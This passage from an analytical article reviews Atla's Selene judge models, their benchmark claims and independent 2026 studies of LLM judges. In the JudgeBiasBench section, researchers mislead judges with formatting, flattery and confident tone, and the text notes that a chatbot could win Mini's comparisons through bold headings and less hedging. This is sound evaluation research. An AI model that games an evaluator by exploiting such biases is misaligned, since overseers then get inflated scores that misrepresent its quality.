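Atla claimed that Selene 1 had a higher average score than DeepSeek's R1, Llama 3.3, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. It also claimed that Selene 1 had the top score on FLASK, MT-Bench, RewardBench and Auto-J.

Beating GPT-4o was less of an achievement than it sounds, because Llama 3.3 70B had already done so in the Mini report, by 0.782 to 0.779, before Atla trained it. SFR-Judge 70B, a specialised judge, came first in that table at 0.791. A month later, Atla named only general models as beaten, which left out the comparison that a customer choosing between specialised judges would have wanted most.

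Atla highlighted FLASK, where Selene 1's marks had a correlation of about 0.71 with human marks. The correlation was 0.687 for Llama 3.3 70B without Atla's training and 0.690 for GPT-4o. If Atla ran the test the same way both times, training added about 0.02 to the larger model's correlation, compared with 0.165 for Mini. Llama 3.3 already graded well, so there was much less for the training to correct.

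The comparison with reasoning models, which include o1, o3-mini and R1, has another weakness. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, but Atla limited them to 2,048 tokens per judgement and every other model to 1,024. A reasoning model can use up 2,048 tokens on a hard maths problem before it reaches a verdict. In the Mini report, Atla counted a response with no readable verdict as wrong. If it did the same here, some of the reasoning models' errors may have been judgements that the limit cut short. A customer who needs quick, cheap grades might reasonably impose such a limit, but the result doesn't show that Selene 1 is a better judge than reasoning models that have enough tokens to finish.

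In its steering test, Atla made the FLASK rubric harsher or reversed it, but the human marks on FLASK follow the original rubric. Comparing Selene 1's marks with the human ones can show that Selene 1's moved in the right direction, but not whether they moved by the right amount, because no one had marked the answers under the harsher rubric.

### What became of RewardBench

Researchers had doubts about RewardBench before Atla released either model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the models to train a chatbot. That finding concerns training rather than grading, but it suggested that small differences at the top of the leaderboard were no longer informative.

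In June 2025 a team that included several of the original researchers published a replacement, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users. The first version had mostly reused prompts from existing tests. In most of the new benchmark, the judge must find the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

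The new version has six sections: factuality, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question), precise instructions and ties. The precise instructions section uses instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program can check. The ties section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good judge should prefer every right answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green.

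Scores fell by about 20 points on average. One reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mini's base model, scored 88.9% on the old benchmark and 72.6% on the new one. The format alone could account for much of this drop. If a judge chose correctly in 89% of comparisons and its errors were independent, it would prefer the right answer to all three wrong ones about 70% of the time (0.89³). Real errors tend to cluster on the same hard prompts, which would reduce this effect, so the new questions were probably harder as well.

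The researchers also found signs that developers had tuned their models to the first version. Scores on the two benchmarks were less closely correlated for other teams' reward models than for those the researchers had trained themselves. Reward models also slightly favored text from their own base model's family, ranking it higher than other reward models did. The researchers drew the answers from 20 different models so that no one family would benefit too much.

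By then the models in Atla's early 2025 comparisons were already dated. The RewardBench 2 table included the newer Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest score at 84.1%.

Both versions of RewardBench were still in use in October 2026. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tested several judges built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The judges scored around 90% on the old version's Chat section but only 32% to 46% on the new version's section for precise instructions.

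## What independent tests found

In 2026, two university teams published tests of many judge models, including Selene models. One team compared the judges' verdicts with programmers' choices, and the other tried to mislead the judges with formatting, flattery and similar tricks.

### Predicting what programmers prefer

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on choices that programmers had already made. For code completion, programmers chose between two continuations offered by an editor extension. For code edits, they highlighted some code, typed an instruction and picked one of two results. For chat, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, asked coding questions and voted between two replies. Each set had about 500 pairs. The labels record which option people preferred, not whether the code worked.

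Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Usable-verdict accuracy leaves out pairs where the judge changed its mind after the swap or gave an invalid answer, and measures how often the remaining verdicts match the programmer's choice. Mittal and colleagues also report an overall accuracy, which they don't formally define. It appears to count all the pairs and give credit only when the judge is right in both orders. In that case,

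$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{share of usable verdicts} \times \text{usable-verdict accuracy}$$

Each pair of percentages in the table shows accuracy on usable verdicts, then overall accuracy. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of verdicts that were usable. For Selene 1 in chat, that is 24.4% divided by 67.4%, or about 36%.

| Judge | Completion | Edits | Chat | Implied usable share in chat |
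|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene Mini | 59.0 / 37.7 | 51.8 / 31.6 | 63.8 / 19.0 | 30% |
| Selene 1 | 62.0 / 46.0 | 54.4 / 30.4 | 67.4 / 24.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.0 / 46.4 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 66.8 / 27.8 | 42% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 63.3 / 48.6 | 56.1 / 32.0 | 61.9 / 51.6 | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.2 / 51.4 | 53.8 / 41.6 | 65.6 / 57.6 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1 / 55.6 | 54.0 / 38.8 | 64.5 / 52.4 | 81% |

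Selene 1 had the highest usable-verdict accuracy of the 13 judges in chat, but that figure covers only about 180 pairs, probably the easier ones. With so few pairs, the 95% margin of error is about seven points, so the lead is weak evidence that Selene 1 is more accurate than the others. Selene 1 agreed with the programmer in both orders on 122 of 500 pairs, close to the 125 expected from random guessing, while GPT-5 mini did so on 288.

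The test's setup probably lowered Selene's scores. Mittal and colleagues cut prompts to 2,048 tokens for Mini and 4,096 for Selene 1, although the Llama base models can read about 128,000. In chat, Selene 1's overall accuracy was 33% on complete prompts and 22% on shortened ones, with an average of 24.4%, which implies that about four-fifths of its chat prompts were cut. This is a rough estimate, because the same calculation doesn't work for edits. The team also used its own prompt instead of Atla's template, so some of the lost verdicts may have been in the wrong format rather than reversed by the swap.

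Even on complete chat prompts, Selene 1 scored far below GPT-5 mini's 57.6%. Llama 3.1 70B is a close relative of Selene 1's base model, without Atla's training. In completion, where only about one in twenty of Selene 1's prompts was cut, Selene 1 and Llama 3.1 70B were level on both measures. This test therefore provides no evidence that Atla's training improved Selene 1's judgement of code.

No judge did well on edits, where the highest usable-verdict accuracy was 56.1%. Human annotators also found the programmers' choices hard to predict. On 30 examples from each set, the majority of annotators agreed with the original programmer on 25 completions, 20 edits and 21 chats. These samples are small, but they suggest much of the disagreement is a matter of taste. In chat, for instance, the judges gave more weight than programmers did to explanations of the code, and less to details specific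 to the problem.

Mittal and colleagues also checked whether good scores on established benchmarks carried over to these tasks, and found only a weak link. Four of the general models and specialised judges they compared had published RewardBench scores. Skywork-Critic had the highest RewardBench score, 93.3%. GPT-5 mini had the lowest, 80.1%, but the best overall accuracy of the four in all three coding tasks. The RewardBench ranking would therefore have misled a customer choosing a judge for code, though four models are too few to establish a pattern. The coding scores used here for GPT-5 mini come from the paper's main results, and its appendix lists different ones.

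### Trying to mislead Selene Mini

A judge model may give a wrong verdict because it is biased or because it doesn't know the answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built JudgeBiasBench to distinguish these causes. They started with pairs of answers that people had compared, then gave the worse answer an irrelevant advantage. To test the effect of confident wording, they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the worse answer sound certain and remove confident language from the better one. To test the influence of majority opinion, they left both answers alone and added a statement that most people preferred the worse one.

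Rewriting can accidentally change which answer is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore checked the rewritten pairs, and the team kept only those where it still agreed with the original human preference. This left 4,504 cases covering 12 kinds of bias. The bias rate is

$$\text{bias rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts that were right before the change}}$$

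Selene Mini judged 3,386 of the original pairs correctly but got 816 of those wrong after the change, a bias rate of about 24%. Only 168 verdicts went from wrong to right, so the changes shifted its verdicts in the intended direction and didn't just add noise. The table compares its bias rates, in percent, with those of two general models and Prometheus 2, an older 7-billion-parameter evaluator model.

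| What favours the worse answer | Selene Mini | Prometheus 2 | Qwen3-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive formatting | 47.9 | 53.2 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| Confident tone | 43.8 | 68.4 | 17.7 | 5.9 |
| Flattering or agreeing with the user | 30.0 | 45.4 | 26.9 | 8.1 |
| Specific-sounding detail | 25.9 | 68.6 | 12.5 | 1.7 |
| Length | 23.9 | 51.2 | 41.2 | 11.2 |
| Citations and authorities | 21.6 | 62.5 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
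| Emotional tone | 20.6 | 51.4 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
| Mention of race in the better answer | 19.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 | 12.7 |
| Claimed majority support | 18.6 | 25.2 | 21.7 | 19.5 |
| Mention of gender in the better answer | 17.4 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 10.3 |
| "Wait, let me think" before the worse answer | 15.6 | 15.2 | 7.1 | 11.9 |
| First position | 15.1 | 30.8 | 45.8 | 9.6 |
| **Overall** | **23.9** | **42.4** | **22.2** | **10.2** |

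Atla's training seems to have made Mini less biased than its base model, which had an overall bias rate of 31.6%. Mini also did better than the three other evaluator models that write out their judgements. But it did no better than Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, and larger general models did far better. Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models resist bias better than fine-tuned judges. However, their comparison includes general models much larger than the evaluators, and Mini's improvement over its own base model suggests the opposite.

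Formatting and a confident tone each reversed more than 40% of Selene Mini's correct verdicts, so a chatbot could do better in Mini's comparisons just by using more bold headings and hedging less.

The 15.1% for position measures bias in only one direction, so it is less reassuring than it looks after the coding test. The position test puts the better answer first, then moves it to second. This detects a judge that favours the first answer but not one that favours the second, because that judge makes its mistakes before the swap.

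Zhou and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks with each pair of answers shown in both orders, and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge was right both times. In JudgeBench, one answer in each pair is objectively correct. RMB and RM-Bench cover a broader mix of preferences. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene Mini | 80.2 | 24.9 | 60.6 | 58.0 |
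| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 62.2 | 30.3 | 57.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5 | 45.4 | 64.2 | 61.7 |

Atla had reported 89.1% on RewardBench. Both results can be right, because a judge that is correct 89.1% of the time in each order could be correct in both orders on as few as 78.2% of pairs. Even on the stricter measure, which requires a correct answer in both orders, Mini scored 18 points higher than its base model and almost 21 points higher than Qwen3-8B.

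Qwen3-8B beat Mini on the other three benchmarks. On JudgeBench, Mini also did worse than its own base model, scoring 24.9%, about what random guessing would produce. Atla's made-to-order critiques may be part of the reason, but the benchmark scores alone can't prove it.

Zhou and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from judges through training. They used GPT-4o to write extra wrong answers with tempting features, such as a false claim backed by an impressive citation. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, on examples of GPT-4o's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts. Its bias rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The same training without the tempting examples lowered it only to 20.7%. The trained model scored 79.7% on RewardBench, nearly matching Selene Mini, and 49.7% on JudgeBench, twice Selene Mini's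 score.

This is good evidence that specialised training can do more than Atla's did, but part of the improvement may be overcorrection. The new judge was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones, which were supposed to be harder. In most of the altered pairs, the feature meant to mislead the judge appears only in the worse answer. A judge can therefore score higher by marking down any answer with citations or confident language, but this would make it underrate good answers that cite their sources.

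### Do trained judges go out of date?

Atla trained Selene on answers from models that existed by early 2025. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines how judges perform when they grade models newer than the ones they learned from. The researchers didn't test Selene, but they trained one of their judges from Selene Mini's base model, with the same kind of objective.

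The researchers used olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. A group of older or smaller models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer, stronger group solved 42% to 50%. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed just by recognising the better model's style. The researchers trained separate judges on each group's answers and tested both on new problems. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the Llama 3.1 8B judges got right with the two answers shown in both orders.

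| Judge | Grading older models | Grading newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8 | 27.8 |
| Trained on older models' answers | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 57.6 | 59.3 |

The judge trained on older answers lost 3.2 points when it graded newer models, but the untrained model lost 3.0, so much of the drop may come from the newer models' mistakes being harder to spot. Singh and colleagues treat such drops as a sign that judges don't keep up, but the gain from retraining is a better measure of how much the old data hurt. Retraining added 4.0 points for this judge, and between 0.3 and 7.6 points across all the judges and training methods on the maths problems.

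Unfamiliar questions were at least as big a problem. The judge trained on newer answers scored 65.2% on fresh answers to problems from its training set, but 59.3% on problems outside it. Even the outdated judge was twice as accurate as the untrained model, so specialised training on a narrow task seems to remain reasonably effective after one generation of new models. Selene had a much broader task, and by late 2026 it would be grading models several generations newer.

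### Consistency without an answer key

Human labels can be unreliable, as the programmers' disagreements showed. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges without them. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 possible pairs of answers, each in both orders, and may declare a tie.

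SAGE measures how often a verdict changes when two answers swap places. It also measures contradictions across the whole set of six answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by counting the minimum number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy version, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard version, where the differences are therefore small.

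Feng and colleagues tested 13 general models and six fine-tuned judges. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general models, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. Most of the specialised training improved consistency, which is the clearest support for evaluator models in any of these studies. Asking a judge to write its own rubric before comparing the answers, which a customer can do with any model, also led to 16.1% fewer changes of verdict when the answers were swapped.

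Across the 13 general models, those with more stable verdicts also tended to be more accurate on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89, though a judge can be consistently wrong. Human judges were inconsistent too, on about a third of pairs for the complex questions.

### General models in 2026

General models have improved a great deal since Atla made its comparisons. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them, but no specialised evaluators, on pairs from 17 public datasets. On 11,765 pairs held back for testing, the best was Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which agreed with the reference labels 72.7% of the time. Gemma 4 31B, which is roughly 90 times smaller and fits on one graphics card, scored 71.6%. Qwen3.5-9B scored 66.7% and Qwen3.5-4B 63.8%.

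Scores varied widely between the datasets behind these averages. Kimi K3 scored 93.1% on pairs from RewardBench and 94.4% on pairs from RewardBench 2, but only 64.0% on votes from Chatbot Arena. General models can now usually pick the right answer when there is one, but they are much worse at predicting which of two acceptable answers a person will prefer.

On the RewardBench pairs, the small Qwen3.5-4B scored 89.1%, the same as Atla reported for Selene Mini. The comparison isn't fair, because Cao and colleagues first screened the pairs with Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same family, and got each overall verdict with the two answers shown in only one order. Still, the result suggests that little remains of the lead Mini had over small general models in January 2025. Small general models with open weights also match Mini on running costs and privacy.

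Cao and colleagues also looked at why judges disagree. They asked each model to compare answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and caution. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of these narrower comparisons, counting only those where both gave a stable answer. Much of the disagreement was over which qualities mattered most. The researchers then kept each model's narrower judgements and used each dataset's labels to learn new weights for them. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, without any change to the models.

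Fine-tuning helped too, with enough data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on about 35,000 labelled pairs, training it separately for each dataset. Its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.9%, matching Kimi K3, a model 700 times larger that had not been fine-tuned. With at most 256 labels per dataset, the gain was only 1.9 points, and two of the other three models they fine-tuned got worse. A small specialised judge can therefore compete with the best general models when its training labels reflect the standard it will apply, but Atla sold Selene already trained, without using the customer's labels.
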